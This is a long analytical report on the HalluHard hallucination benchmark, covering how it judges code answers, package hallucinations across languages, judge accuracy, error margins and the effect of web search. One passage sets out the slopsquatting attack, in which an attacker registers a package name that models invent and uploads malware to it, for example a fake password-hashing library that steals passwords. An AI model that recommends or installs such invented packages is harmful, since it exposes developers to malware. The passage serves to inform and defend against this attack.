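For programming questions, HalluHard's judge assesses each answer as a whole. An answer counts as a hallucination if it installs, imports or calls even one thing that does not exist.

Fan and colleagues dropped the claim-by-claim method for code answers because a line of code often makes no sense without the rest of the program. For example, if an answer defines a function called `merge_peers` and uses it twenty lines later, a judge that saw only the later line would search the web for `merge_peers`, find nothing and report that the function was invented. Code answers also rarely contain citations, so the usual method would have little to check.

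### Three kinds of error

Programmers rely on packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that other people publish in public registries. Python's registry is PyPI, and a program called pip downloads packages from it. The programmer then imports the package and calls its functions. A model can invent something at each step, and Fan and colleagues give examples of all three:

- Installation: `pip install pandas-pro==9.4.1` asks for a package that does not exist. An invented version of a real package also counts.
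- Import: `from numpy import dataframe` names a real package for numerical work, but NumPy contains nothing called `dataframe`.
- Function call: `pandas.read_jsonl("data.jsonl")` calls a function that the real package pandas does not have, and `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)` gives a real function an invented argument.

These are good guesses. Pandas can read that kind of file, for instance, but through a function called `read_json` with an extra setting.

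The judge, GPT-5-mini with web search, reads the code without running it. It gives a separate yes or no for each kind of error, moving on to the next once it finds one example. Its instructions for function calls also cover "incorrect claims about behavior", which is broader than the definition in the paper's main text. An answer can therefore fail even if its code would run, for example by describing a real function wrongly.

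The one-error rule makes long programs more likely to fail. If each call had a 2% chance of being invented, independently of the others, an answer with $n$ calls would fail with probability $1 - 0.98^n$, which is 18% for ten calls and 45% for thirty. A model that writes a full program can therefore score worse than one that gives a short sketch, even if both make mistakes at the same rate per line.

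The judge's instructions include the answer under review but not the earlier conversation. If a model defines a function in its first answer and calls it in its second, the judge could mistake the function for an invented one. The effect is probably small, since error rates on code fall in later turns.

Fan and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on research and legal claims, but they report no such comparison for code. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) suggests where their judge might go wrong on code. It used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge code and compared the model's verdicts with human labels for 138 answers. The verdicts matched the labels on 94% of answers, and most of the disagreements concerned answers that used a real package but invented part of what it offers. Errors in function calls are also the most common kind in HalluHard.

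Checking is also difficult because some Python packages have one name for installation and another for import. A programmer installs Pillow, for example, but imports `PIL`. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) first classified 127 package names as invented by all five models in his study, then found on rechecking that 26 were correct import names of real packages. HalluHard's judge can look up such cases, but it may not find the answer for an obscure package.

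### The original design and the security risk

*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) is the source of HalluHard's method for programming questions. It tested 11 models with requests for code in Python, JavaScript and Rust, made by combining seven phrasings with 13 tasks, such as connecting to a particular database. One phrasing is "Give examples of five <language> libraries which <task>". HalluHard's question about Scala libraries for a gossip protocol uses the same template and has a stray capital letter where the task begins.

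Krishna and colleagues checked only package names. Their program compared the imports in each answer with the packages registered before the model's training data ended. A package registered later counted as invented, because the model could not have learned about it. HalluHard's judge searches the current web, so it would probably accept a name that the model made up and somebody later registered.

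An attacker may register a package name that a model has made up. In an example from Krishna and colleagues, a developer asks for Python code to store a password safely, and the model imports `securehashlib`, which does not exist. An attacker who has seen models suggest this name can register it and upload a package that hashes passwords as expected but also sends them to the attacker. The next developer who follows the model's advice installs it. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the name "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

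*Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, by Willison, recounts an early experiment showing that people do install packages whose names models made up. Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and noticed that they kept recommending `pip install huggingface-cli`, although the correct name was `huggingface[cli]`. He published a harmless package under the wrong name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months.

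Newer models still invent packages. Churilov gave five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 the roughly 40,000 prompts that an earlier team had used on models from 2024. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist, about the same rate as for the best commercial models of 2024. After the recheck, there were 104 invented names that all five models had produced, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models by registering just one of them.

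Attackers have been slow to register the package names that models invent. Churilov found that people had registered only about 1% of them within six months, and some of those registrations may be harmless. But at least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Invented functions do not carry this risk because they give an attacker nothing to register. Calling one usually just crashes the program.

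### Results by programming language

The table below shows the percentage of code answers with at least one error, for models from late 2025 without web search. The last row is an average over all 17 configurations, including the two with search.

| Model | Python | R | Scala | Elixir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 56.7 | 62.7 | 80.0 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5 | 28.7 | 47.3 | 63.3 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 34.7 | 40.0 | 41.3 | 48.7 |
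| GPT-5.2-thinking | 30.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 29.3 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.3 | 21.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 59.7 | 72.0 | 81.3 | 85.3 |
| Average | 35.2 | 45.1 | 53.2 | 54.2 |

Python has the lowest hallucination rate, or ties for it, in every configuration except GPT-5.2-thinking, where R is lower by less than a percentage point. GPT-5 hallucinates more than twice as often in Elixir as in Python, while Claude Opus 4.5 does only slightly worse in Elixir than in Python and has its highest rate in R. Each rate is based on about 150 answers, so the gap between Python and Elixir is about fifty answers for GPT-5 but only about five for Opus, a difference that could easily be chance.

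Thinking lowered GPT-5's hallucination rate in three of the four languages but raised it in Python, from 28.7% to 34.7%. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with its Python rate rising from 22.7% to 30.0%. One possible reason is that thinking leads to longer programs, which would hurt most in a language where the model already knew most of the functions. Fan and colleagues do not report how long the code answers were.

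The HalluHard paper reports more errors in function calls than in imports and installation. It suggests this is because the names of packages and functions appear all over the web, while the details of what a function does are mostly confined to its documentation. That is plausible, but much of the difference may arise simply because a typical program imports a few packages and calls dozens of functions, which gives a model many more chances to get a call wrong.

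### Does the language gap come from rare knowledge?

Fan and colleagues take the low Python rates as further evidence that models hallucinate more about things they rarely saw in training. Python is one of the most widely used languages, while Elixir is niche. The narrow gap for Claude Opus 4.5 also fits this explanation, if a more capable model remembers more of the rare material.

Languages also differ in the size of their package registries. When Krishna and colleagues counted in January 2025, JavaScript's registry had about 3.4 million packages, Python's had 600,000 and Rust's had 170,000. A made-up name is more likely to match a real package in a larger registry. Elixir's registry is much smaller than Python's, so a made-up name there is more likely to show up as an error. A small registry may also not contain five libraries for the task in the question, however well the model knows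 the registry.

The judge could also widen the gap. It has to confirm from web pages that a function exists, and there are fewer pages about Elixir packages. If it sometimes treats missing documentation as a missing function, it will do so more often for less common languages.

In comparisons of other languages, hallucination rates don't consistently follow popularity. All five of Churilov's models invented packages more often in Python than in JavaScript, although both languages are very common. Dasu and colleagues found the reverse when they named a fictional package in the question, with models going along with 94% of requests for JavaScript packages and 63% of those for Python ones. The type of question evidently matters as well as the language. Rare knowledge probably explains part of the gap between Python and Elixir, but testing this properly would require an estimate of how much training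 text covers each package, which HalluHard does not have.

### When the request is impossible

HalluHard's request for five Scala libraries may be partly impossible. Dasu and colleagues tested how 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handle 270 requests that no program can satisfy. Some of these requests name a package that was never published, and others require something that a theorem proves impossible, such as counting the exact number of distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory.

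The models wrote unfounded code in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. In most of the remaining cases, they helped in a legitimate way, such as by correcting a misspelled package name. On 91 similar but solvable tasks, the 17 models wrongly refused only once in total.

One request was for `dotenv-vault-lite`, a fictional JavaScript package for loading a program's settings. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip.

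Larger models were much better at recognising theoretically impossible requests. Models with up to 7 billion parameters wrote code for 84% of these requests, compared with 32% for models with at least 80 billion. For requests involving fictional packages and features, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. This makes sense because textbooks explain why certain algorithms cannot exist, but there is no similar reference for nonexistent packages.

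Models also wrote unfounded code more often for requests worded as an example for internal documentation (64%) than for those worded as coming from someone learning the language (43%). HalluHard's programming questions also sound like ordinary requests, but they do not name fictional packages. Dasu and colleagues set traps, so their 54% is not an estimate of how often models invent things in normal programming work.

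### Would ordinary tools catch these errors?

In July 2026, the AI researcher Florian Brand objected that models now work with linters, which look for mistakes in code without running it, and package managers such as pip, which install packages. HalluHard gives the model no such tools for its code answers. Maksym Andriushchenko, one of HalluHard's creators, replied that HalluHard is still useful for ranking models, but that a test is needed with full coding agents, which are models that can edit files, run commands and respond to the results.

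Brand's point is strong for many of the errors HalluHard counts. If a package doesn't exist, pip reports an error, and an agent can look for another one. A call to `pandas.read_jsonl` fails when the program reaches it. The invented argument to `json.loads` is harder to catch with a linter, because the function accepts extra arguments and passes them on, but running the line raises an error. An agent that tests its code would probably fix most such errors before the user saw them.

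But a successful installation doesn't prove that the model knew the package. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) points out that pip fails harmlessly on an unregistered name but installs malicious software if an attacker has registered the name. A made-up name can also match an unrelated package. In the study by Dasu and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7 recommended `pywfm` for reading files from an oscilloscope, an instrument that displays electrical signals. A package with that name exists, but it is for a machine-learning method.

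Other mistakes produce no error message. Dasu and colleagues estimated that 47% of the unfounded answers would fail at installation, import or a function call, while 43% would run and be wrong only in what they claimed to do. In one case, gpt-oss-120B invented a quotation from an Intel manual to justify a method of sharing data between processor cores. The code uses only real functions, so neither a linter nor a package manager would flag it. Impossible requests produce more of these cases than ordinary requests do. Because those tools can miss such errors, an agent also needs tests of whether the program does what the user asked.

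Andriushchenko's claim about rankings holds best for models without tools. Tools can change the order. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer coding errors than GPT-5.2-thinking, but with web search it made more. Models may differ just as much in their ability to check and repair code, which HalluHard's code score does not measure.

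## What the percentage counts and how precise it is

HalluHard's headline score is an average of four percentages, and they do not all count the same thing. For legal, research and medical questions, Fan and colleagues count claims:

$$H = \frac{\text{hallucinated claims}}{\text{extracted and verifiable claims}} \times 100\%$$

For programming questions, they count whole answers:

$$H = \frac{\text{hallucinated answers}}{\text{all answers}} \times 100\%$$

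A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either of the judge's two checks, and a code answer counts as hallucinated if it contains any invented item.

### From sampled claims to one number

Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the 250 seed questions in each of the three domains with citations. With three answers per question and up to five checked claims per answer, the score for each of these domains is based on at most 1,500 claims. They used all 200 programming questions, which gave 600 answers. The published scores therefore come from 500 of the 950 seed questions.

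The number of claims is often below 1,500 because some answers contain fewer than five claims. In law, Claude Opus 4.5 without web search produced 1,454 claims at its default setting and 1,184 at a setting that makes it reason less.

Fan and colleagues do not explain whether "verifiable" in the first formula covers claims that the judge cannot check because a website blocks it. The judge does not fail these claims, so if they stay in the count, models that often cite blocked sites get slightly better scores than they should.

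For Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, the four domain scores are 33.0% in law, 29.6% in research, 29.2% in medicine and 29.0% in programming. The headline figure is their plain average:

$$\frac{33.0 + 29.6 + 29.2 + 29.0}{4} = 30.2$$

The mixture of units hardly matters here, because the four scores happen to be close together. The three claim-based scores alone average 30.6%.

It matters much more for GPT-5.2-thinking with web search, which averages 38.2% overall but 45.7% on the three claim-based scores, because its low programming score (15.8%) pulls the overall average down. It trails Opus by 8 points overall and by 15 on the claim-based scores, but leads by 13 in programming. The overall average is therefore a poor guide for someone choosing a model for a literature review.

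Without web search, Opus averages 60.0%, but its rate isn't close to that in any single domain. It is 25.7% in programming, 44.8% in law, and about 85% in both research and medicine.

The choice of unit also affects a model's failure rate. One invented function fails an entire program, whereas one bad claim in a long legal answer counts as only one failure among the claims sampled. If the judge counted function calls separately, the failure rates for programming would be much lower. Reiter (2025), in *defining hallucination is not straightforward*, mentions earlier research which found that the number of hallucinations in a text can depend on how someone analyses it. In HalluHard, a sentence that gets one of two points wrong has a failure rate of 100% if the extractor leaves it whole and 50% if it splits the sentence into two claims.

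### Unsupported claims and false claims

A score of 30% does not mean that 30% of the model's statements are false, since a true statement can fail the judge's checks and a false one can pass them or go unchecked. Fan and colleagues do not report how many of the failed claims were untrue, so nobody can convert the score into a rate of false statements.

Support is also a matter of degree. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, argue that labeling a claim only "supported" or "unsupported" hides too much. They gave four commercial AI systems a paragraph stating that a fictional company's "total revenue" had reached $847.2 million, then asked for the company's revenue. One system repeated the figure exactly, and another rounded it to "over $847 million". A third wrote "revenue" instead of "total revenue", which assumes the two are the same. All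 the answers were supported in the ordinary sense, but a careful reader would want to check some more than others.

HalluHard sets a strict threshold within this range by forbidding inference. Many of the disputed verdicts described below concern claims near that threshold.

Nor does the score give the share of answers that contain a mistake. If each claim had a 30.2% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure among five claims would be

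$$1 - (1 - 0.302)^5 \approx 83\%$$

Whole answers usually contain more than five claims. The ten research answers that Fan and colleagues had people check yielded 128 claims, or about 13 each. If errors were independent, nearly every answer of that length would contain one. Real errors are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a case will probably get several claims about it wrong, while its answers to easier questions may have no errors. If errors clustered completely, only 30% of answers would have any. The true share is between these extremes, and HalluHard's published results do not include it.

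Studies that count whole answers tend to produce higher figures. The European Broadcasting Union counted whole answers when it examined how AI assistants respond to questions about the news, and found serious errors in 45% of them and at least one problem in 81%, according to Tom's Guide's *45% of AI-generated news is wrong, new study warns*. The problems included outdated information, misleading phrasing and missing sources. Neither figure is comparable with HalluHard's 30%.

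Readers could also easily misread The Decoder's phrase "nearly a third of all cases" by taking a "case" to be an answer. Fan and colleagues are partly to blame, since a caption in their paper also refers to "cases" and their website defines hallucinations as "ungrounded factual mistakes". It would be more accurate to say that about 30% of the cited claims sampled from the model's answers failed a strict check against their sources, and that 29% of its code answers contained something invented.

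### How often people agree with the judge

The accuracy of these percentages depends on the automatic judge. Fan and colleagues first tested it on the ten research answers. The two postgraduate students who had extracted the claims from those answers also gave their own verdicts on each claim. Fan and colleagues then compared the students' consensus with the verdicts of the automatic judge, of SAFE, and of the OpenAI model that searches the web by itself.

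| Comparison on research claims | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI judge with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge did best on content, the harder check, but its lead over the OpenAI judge may be only three claims. The percentages are consistent with 87 correct verdicts out of 99 for HalluHard's judge, 84 for the OpenAI judge and 81 for SAFE. With only 99 claims, the real rate of agreement for HalluHard's judge could be anywhere from about 80% to 93%, even if the claims were independent of one another.

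The 99 claims are also fewer than the 120 that both students extracted. The comparison probably left out claims on which the students disagreed, which are likely the hardest. If so, the judge would do somewhat worse on the full set.

Agreement rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many claims should have failed, which Fan and colleagues do not report. If the students had rejected 80% of the claims, a judge that failed every claim without reading it would have agreed with them 80% of the time, nearly as often as SAFE did.

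For law, Fan and colleagues had one person with internet access check the judge's verdicts on 100 claims. That person agreed with 94% of the verdicts on references and 86% of those on content. These rates are close to those for research, but someone asked whether a verdict is right may be more inclined to accept it than someone who starts from scratch, as the students did.

The HalluHard paper reports no such check for medicine, so the medical scores depend on the assumption that the judge interprets guidelines about as accurately as research papers and court opinions.

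### Mistakes in both directions

Some of the judge's errors make models look worse than they are. For example, it rejected a citation of Heller and Hollabaugh's physics education article over a single page number, though a reader could easily have found the article from the citation.

Other errors by the judge make models look better. One model cited a trademark case about "Fish-Fri", Zatarain's coating mix for fried fish. US law protects a name that describes a product less readily than one that hints at what it is. The model cited the case for a general rule that a pun's double meaning doesn't help a name gain protection if its main commercial impression immediately describes the product. The benchmark's judge passed the claim because the court treated the phonetic spelling of "Fish-Fri" as descriptive. The human annotator failed it because the court was discussing one product name and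 set out no broader rule for puns. The annotator was right under the judge's own instructions, which allow no inference.

People make similar mistakes. When the students disagreed about a reference, sometimes one had forgotten to check a detail. More often, the citation gave only an author and a year, and one student accepted a plausible match that the other found had little to do with the subject. When they disagreed about whether a source's content supported a claim, one wanted the source to use the claim's own terms, while the other was satisfied if the idea was clearly there.

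More detailed instructions might not settle such disputes. Sarkar and colleagues cite research in which even highly detailed scoring rules brought model judges only slightly closer to human judgements. A better judge could not remove all of the disagreement, because part of it comes from the concept of support itself.

### How large the sampling error is

Fan and colleagues describe their sample of claims as large enough for a reliable estimate. They give no error margins, but rough ones can be calculated.

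As an illustration, take one domain with 1,500 claims and a failure rate of 30%. If the claims were independent, the usual 95% margin would be

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{1500}} \approx 2.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

But the 1,500 claims come from only 100 conversations, with 15 claims in each. Claims from one conversation share a topic and often a source, so the fifteenth adds less information than the first. Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview several people in one household. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction, known as the design effect:

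$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(n - 1)$$

Here *n* is the number of claims per conversation, and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than claims from different conversations) to 1 (all pass or all fail). The margin is multiplied by the square root of DEFF. HalluHard's value of ρ is unknown. If it were 0.2, DEFF would be 3.8, so the 1,500 claims would carry as much information as about 395 independent ones, and the margin would rise to 4.5 points. If ρ were 1, the margin would be 9 points.

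Such corrections are often large in tests of language models. *evalci* (2026), which presents a program for calculating these margins, cites a finding that the corrected margins can be more than three times as wide as the ones people usually report.

The average over four domains is more precise than the figure for any one of them. On the same assumptions, the 30.2% average has a margin of error of about 1.4 points if all claims and answers are independent, and 2.2 points if ρ is 0.2. The 8-point gap between Opus and GPT-5.2-thinking, both with web search, is too large to be due to chance, but their gap in law, 33.0% against 35.6%, could easily be.

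Fan and colleagues also tested GLM-4.7-thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, at three settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Its legal scores were 67.7%, 64.6% and 69.4%, while its average over all four domains stayed between 77.1% and 77.5%. If temperature makes almost no difference, as they conclude, these amount to three runs of the same test. A score in one domain can then shift by nearly five points between runs, so small differences between models in one domain deserve little weight.

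### How much the judge's errors could matter

A larger sample would shrink the sampling error but would do nothing about mistakes by the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how such mistakes distort a score and how to correct for them, using a formula that dates from 1978. Applied to hallucination rates, it starts from two facts about the judge: the share *a* of unsupported claims that it fails, and the share *b* of supported claims that it passes. If the true rate is *t*, the measured rate *h* will be

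$$h = a\,t + (1 - b)(1 - t)$$

The first term covers unsupported claims that the judge catches, and the second covers supported claims that it wrongly fails. Solving for the true rate gives

$$t = \frac{h + b - 1}{a + b - 1}$$

For a second illustration, assume that the judge is right 88% of the time on both kinds of claim, close to its agreement with the students on content. A measured rate of 30.2% then becomes

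$$t = \frac{0.302 + 0.88 - 1}{0.88 + 0.88 - 1} \approx 24\%$$

For example, if 240 of 1,000 claims are actually unsupported, the judge catches 211 of them and misses 29. It also wrongly fails 91 of the 760 supported claims. The total is 302 failures, more than the true 240, because there are so many more supported claims to misjudge.

A measured rate of 60% is instead too low, and the true rate would be about 63%. An imperfect judge of this kind moves every score towards 50%. On these assumptions, web search helps Opus more than the published figures show, because the gap between its scores with and without search is 39 points rather than 30.

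No evidence supports the assumption that both kinds of error are equally common. Fan and colleagues give examples of each kind but don't count them. If 12% of all verdicts were wrong and every error were a false alarm, the true rate would be about 18% instead of 30.2%. If every error were a missed hallucination, it would be about 42%. Both kinds occur, so neither extreme can be right, but the wide range shows that an overall agreement rate is little help in estimating the size of the bias.

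Lee and colleagues also account for the limited number of the judge's verdicts that people have checked. With 100 hand-checked claims, half of them supported and half not, their method would put a margin of roughly 10 points either way around the 24%, several times the sampling error of the headline score. Paying people to check more verdicts would therefore improve the precision of the HalluHard score more than spending the same money on judging more answers.

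All this affects the scores themselves more than the models' ranking, because the same judge scored every model. The ranking could still be distorted if the judge made more mistakes on some models than on others. For example, the judge has trouble finding obscure sources, so a model that cites little-known but real cases would lose more points than one that cites only famous ones.

### The missing measure of completeness

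HalluHard measures the share of a model's claims that are correct, which researchers call precision, but not how much of the question the model answered, which they call recall. A model can usually raise its precision by saying less, which lowers its recall.

Fan and colleagues recognise the problem and argue that their sampling reduces it, because the judge checks the same number of claims from a long answer as from a short one. This stops long answers from dominating the score, but it doesn't reward a model for covering more ground. Suppose two models answer the question about protein kinase inhibitors. One makes five safe statements that appear in every guideline. The other makes the same five and adds fifteen about particular drugs, and five of those added statements fail the check. Sampling five claims from each answer would give the first model a rate of 0% and the second a rate of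 25% on average, even though the second supplied three times as many supported claims.

An answer stating that the model can't verify anything contributes no claims, so the model's score depends only on the answers in which it makes claims. Giving such an answer may be right when the model lacks the information but would be unhelpful otherwise, and the hallucination rate alone can't distinguish the two cases.

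Measuring completeness would require a list of what a good answer should contain. KnowMT-Bench, another multi-turn benchmark that Fan and colleagues discuss, has such lists of "must-have" facts. For HalluHard, experts would have to write a list for every seed question, and nobody could prepare lists for the second and third turns because the user model makes up the follow-ups during the test. Publishing the average number of supported claims per answer beside each hallucination rate would be easier and would partly address the problem.

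### A benchmark with known answers

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about the judge if they control the facts of the world on which they test models. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark of this kind. It defines a hallucination as a claim that is false in a fully specified "reference world", and the researchers decide separately how much of that world the model sees.

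The simplest worlds are small grid maps with objects, doors, fires and pressure plates. The program that runs the map tracks where everything is, so it can mark an answer about how many keys are in a room, or what will happen after the next move, without a judge or a human annotator. A second set of questions uses chess positions, and a chess program works out the answers. The third set uses records of software tasks on a Linux computer. Fixed rules score these answers too, but a language model wrote the questions from changes in the computer's files, so an occasional question could be faulty.

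Because the worlds are artificial, Liu and colleagues can change one thing at a time. Their results show that an average can hide a serious weakness even when every answer is graded accurately. On the maps, GPT-5.5 with thinking was wrong on 5.0% of questions overall. Its error rate was only 0.4% on questions about what was directly visible, but 25.3% on those that required it to work out the consequences of an action. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, was wrong on 9.3% of questions overall and 47.4% of those about consequences.

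None of these figures can be compared with HalluHard's 30%. Many of HalluWorld's errors are failures to follow a chain of events, which Fan and colleagues would class as faulty reasoning. HalluWorld's answers are also short and in a fixed form, such as a number, a position or a yes. Nobody can build a reference world for everything a model might write about cancer drugs or the law of evidence, so a test of open-ended answers in those fields still needs a judge that reads sources.

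Known answers could still help check that judge. Researchers could take real court opinions and papers, write claims that match them, and then alter half of the claims in known ways, for example by changing a year or overstating a result. The judge's verdicts would show how often it accepts unsupported claims and how often it rejects supported ones. Lee and colleagues' formula requires these two rates, and a few hundred such claims in each domain would give much more precise estimates of them than the present validation does.

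## What web search fixes and what it leaves

Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without web search. Search cut the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2-thinking from 53.8% to 38.2%. Opus hallucinated more than GPT-5.2-thinking without search, but less with it.

Each model used the search function in its maker's API at the default settings. The seed questions and the demand for citations were the same in both runs, but the follow-up questions usually differed. The table gives the hallucination rates in percent.

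| Domain | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Research and medicine account for over 90% of Opus's improvement. GPT-5.2-thinking improved less in those two domains but halved its error rate in programming. Two of the eight scores got worse with search, GPT-5.2-thinking's in law and Opus's in programming.

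### Law and programming

Both increases could be due to chance. In law, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate rose by 2.1 points. With about 1,500 claims in each run, the margin of error on that difference would be 3.4 points even if the claims were independent, which they are not. In programming, Opus's faulty answers rose from about 154 out of 600 to 174, an increase of about 3 points, with a margin of error of about 5. Thirteen of the 20 extra errors were in Elixir, while the rate in R did not change. Search probably did no harm in these two cases, though it did not visibly help.

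Opus's result in programming is odd, because GPT-5.2-thinking went from about 193 faulty answers to 95 with web search and improved in all four languages. Package documentation is on the web, so a model can look up a function before calling it. Perhaps Opus rarely did so because it could already write plausible code without searching, but Fan and colleagues do not report how often either model searched.

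Law is difficult for search in general. Magesh and colleagues point out that a legal question may have no single document that answers it, and that a passage with the right wording can come from the wrong court or the wrong decade. They asked Lexis+ AI, a commercial research tool for lawyers, about notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten. The tool offered a real 2010 case by a different judge. Its search had probably matched the word "judge" and the surname of the plaintiff, William Luther.

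HalluHard's judge would not penalize every mistake of this kind. The demand for exact page numbers may be a bigger obstacle, because a model may not be able to confirm them if it finds only a free online copy of a case, as the judge did with *Chapa*.

### References improved more evenly than content

For research questions, Fan and colleagues report reference failures and content failures separately. With search, reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. Content failures fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus.

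Subtracting the reference failure rate from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that fail on content alone. For GPT-5.2-thinking with search, that is 52.6 − 6.4 = 46.2%. The next table shows this figure for all four runs, per 1,000 claims.

| Model | Bad reference | Sound reference, unsupported content | Passes both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 281 | 472 | 247 |
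| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 64 | 462 | 474 |
| Opus 4.5, no search | 386 | 454 | 160 |
| Opus 4.5, search | 70 | 226 | 704 |

Web search helped GPT-5.2-thinking describe its sources more accurately, though about half of its soundly referenced claims still went beyond their sources. The share of these claims that failed on content fell from 66% to 49%. The number that failed hardly changed, because search also raised the number of soundly referenced claims from 719 to 936. If the share had stayed at 66%, the model's overall hallucination rate with search would have been about 68%, not 52.6%.

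For Opus, the same share fell from 74% to 24%. Without search, Opus was worse than GPT-5.2-thinking at both references and content. With search, the two models had almost the same rate of bad references, so the 23-point gap between them in research comes from content.

These shares cover different claims with and without search, because a model with search cites papers it finds rather than papers it remembers. Some of the improvement could come from this change in what the model claims.

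The Decoder reported that Opus's content failures "fell much less" than its reference failures. This is true in relative terms, since reference failures fell by 82% and content failures by 65%. In percentage points, however, content failures fell more, by 54 points compared with 32 for reference failures.

Some of the remaining reference failures may be the judge's mistakes. Only 6–7% of references failed with search, and the judge disagreed with the annotators on about 3% of references, so false alarms could make up a good part of the failures. False alarms could not account for the unsupported content in 46% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims.

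### Why Opus gained more from search

One explanation Fan and colleagues offer for the remaining content failures is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links in their search results. A model may then have only the title, author names, abstract and a few lines of text. That is enough to cite the paper correctly but not to describe its methods or detailed results, which fits the pattern of sound references and unsupported content.

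If both models had this limitation, it can't by itself explain why GPT-5.2-thinking did so much worse. The other explanation is that Claude cited many more encyclopedia-style pages, while GPT more often found research papers. A model can usually open an encyclopedia page, which tends to state its facts plainly, but GPT would have been describing papers that it could not read in full.

The law scores offer a rough test of whether the choice of source matters, because the instructions there call for cases and law articles, which gives the models less freedom to choose an easier kind of source. If the choice matters, the gap between the models should be smaller in law. With search, the gap is less than 3 points in law, compared with 20 in medicine and 23 in research. This is only weak support, because GPT-5.2-thinking was already 11 points ahead of Opus in law without search, and the domains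 differ in many other ways.

HalluHard's judge may also favour encyclopedias, because the limited text it reads covers more of a short article than of a long paper. A true claim about a detail in a paper is therefore more likely to fail.

Fan and colleagues do not report failure rates by source type. Someone with their data could group the claims by whether they cite a paper or an encyclopedia, then compare the two models within each group. If GPT-5.2-thinking did as well as Opus on encyclopedia pages, the gap between them would mostly reflect which sources they cite, not how accurately they report the contents.

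That would matter to users, because the easier source isn't always the better one. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. HalluHard tests existence and support but not adequacy. A general encyclopedia could support a statement about a cancer drug and still be a poor basis for treating a patient.

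*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In that study, 14 models searched the web and wrote cited reports on various research topics. A language model then read each cited page and judged whether it supported the claim. Opus 4.5 had the highest share of supported claims, 76.8%, while GPT-5.2 had 58.8%. In HalluHard, the corresponding shares among research claims with a sound reference are 76% and 51%.

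The near-identical figures for Opus are partly coincidence, since the questions and judges differ. Onweller and colleagues also treat a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, even if the model may not have meant it to cover all of them. But they told the models to do at least a minimum amount of searching, so GPT's lower support in their study is unlikely to be just the result of not searching.

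### Models without a search score

Only two of the 17 configurations in the HalluHard paper had web search. Fan and colleagues did not test Gemini with search because their judge could not open its links, and they did not test the open-weight models with it because those models' APIs had no built-in search.

Opus's 30.2% is the better of two scores with search, and a third model might have beaten it. Fan and colleagues could have connected an outside search service to DeepSeek or Kimi, but the score would then have depended partly on how well they connected it. Even the published scores measure a model together with its maker's search tool, which determines the pages the model sees.

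Other studies have tested Gemini with search. In one, by Onweller and colleagues, the cited pages supported 48.5% of the claims by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 45.2% of those by Gemini 3 Flash, both lower than the share for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro is newer than the Gemini 3 Pro in HalluHard, so its result is only a rough indication of how Gemini 3 Pro would have done. The open-weight models in the study mostly failed to produce a cited report, succeeding on 17–40% of the questions, but the study did not test the open-weight models in HalluHard.

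### Legal tools, medical answers and news

Studies of older systems also found that retrieval helps models cite real sources more than it helps them use those sources accurately. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. The tools hallucinated on 17–33% of questions, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. They search curated legal databases, so unreliable web pages can't have caused these errors.

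LexisNexis advertised that Lexis+ AI delivers "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". As Magesh and colleagues point out, this can be true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. A tool could meet that standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer, even where the case was irrelevant.

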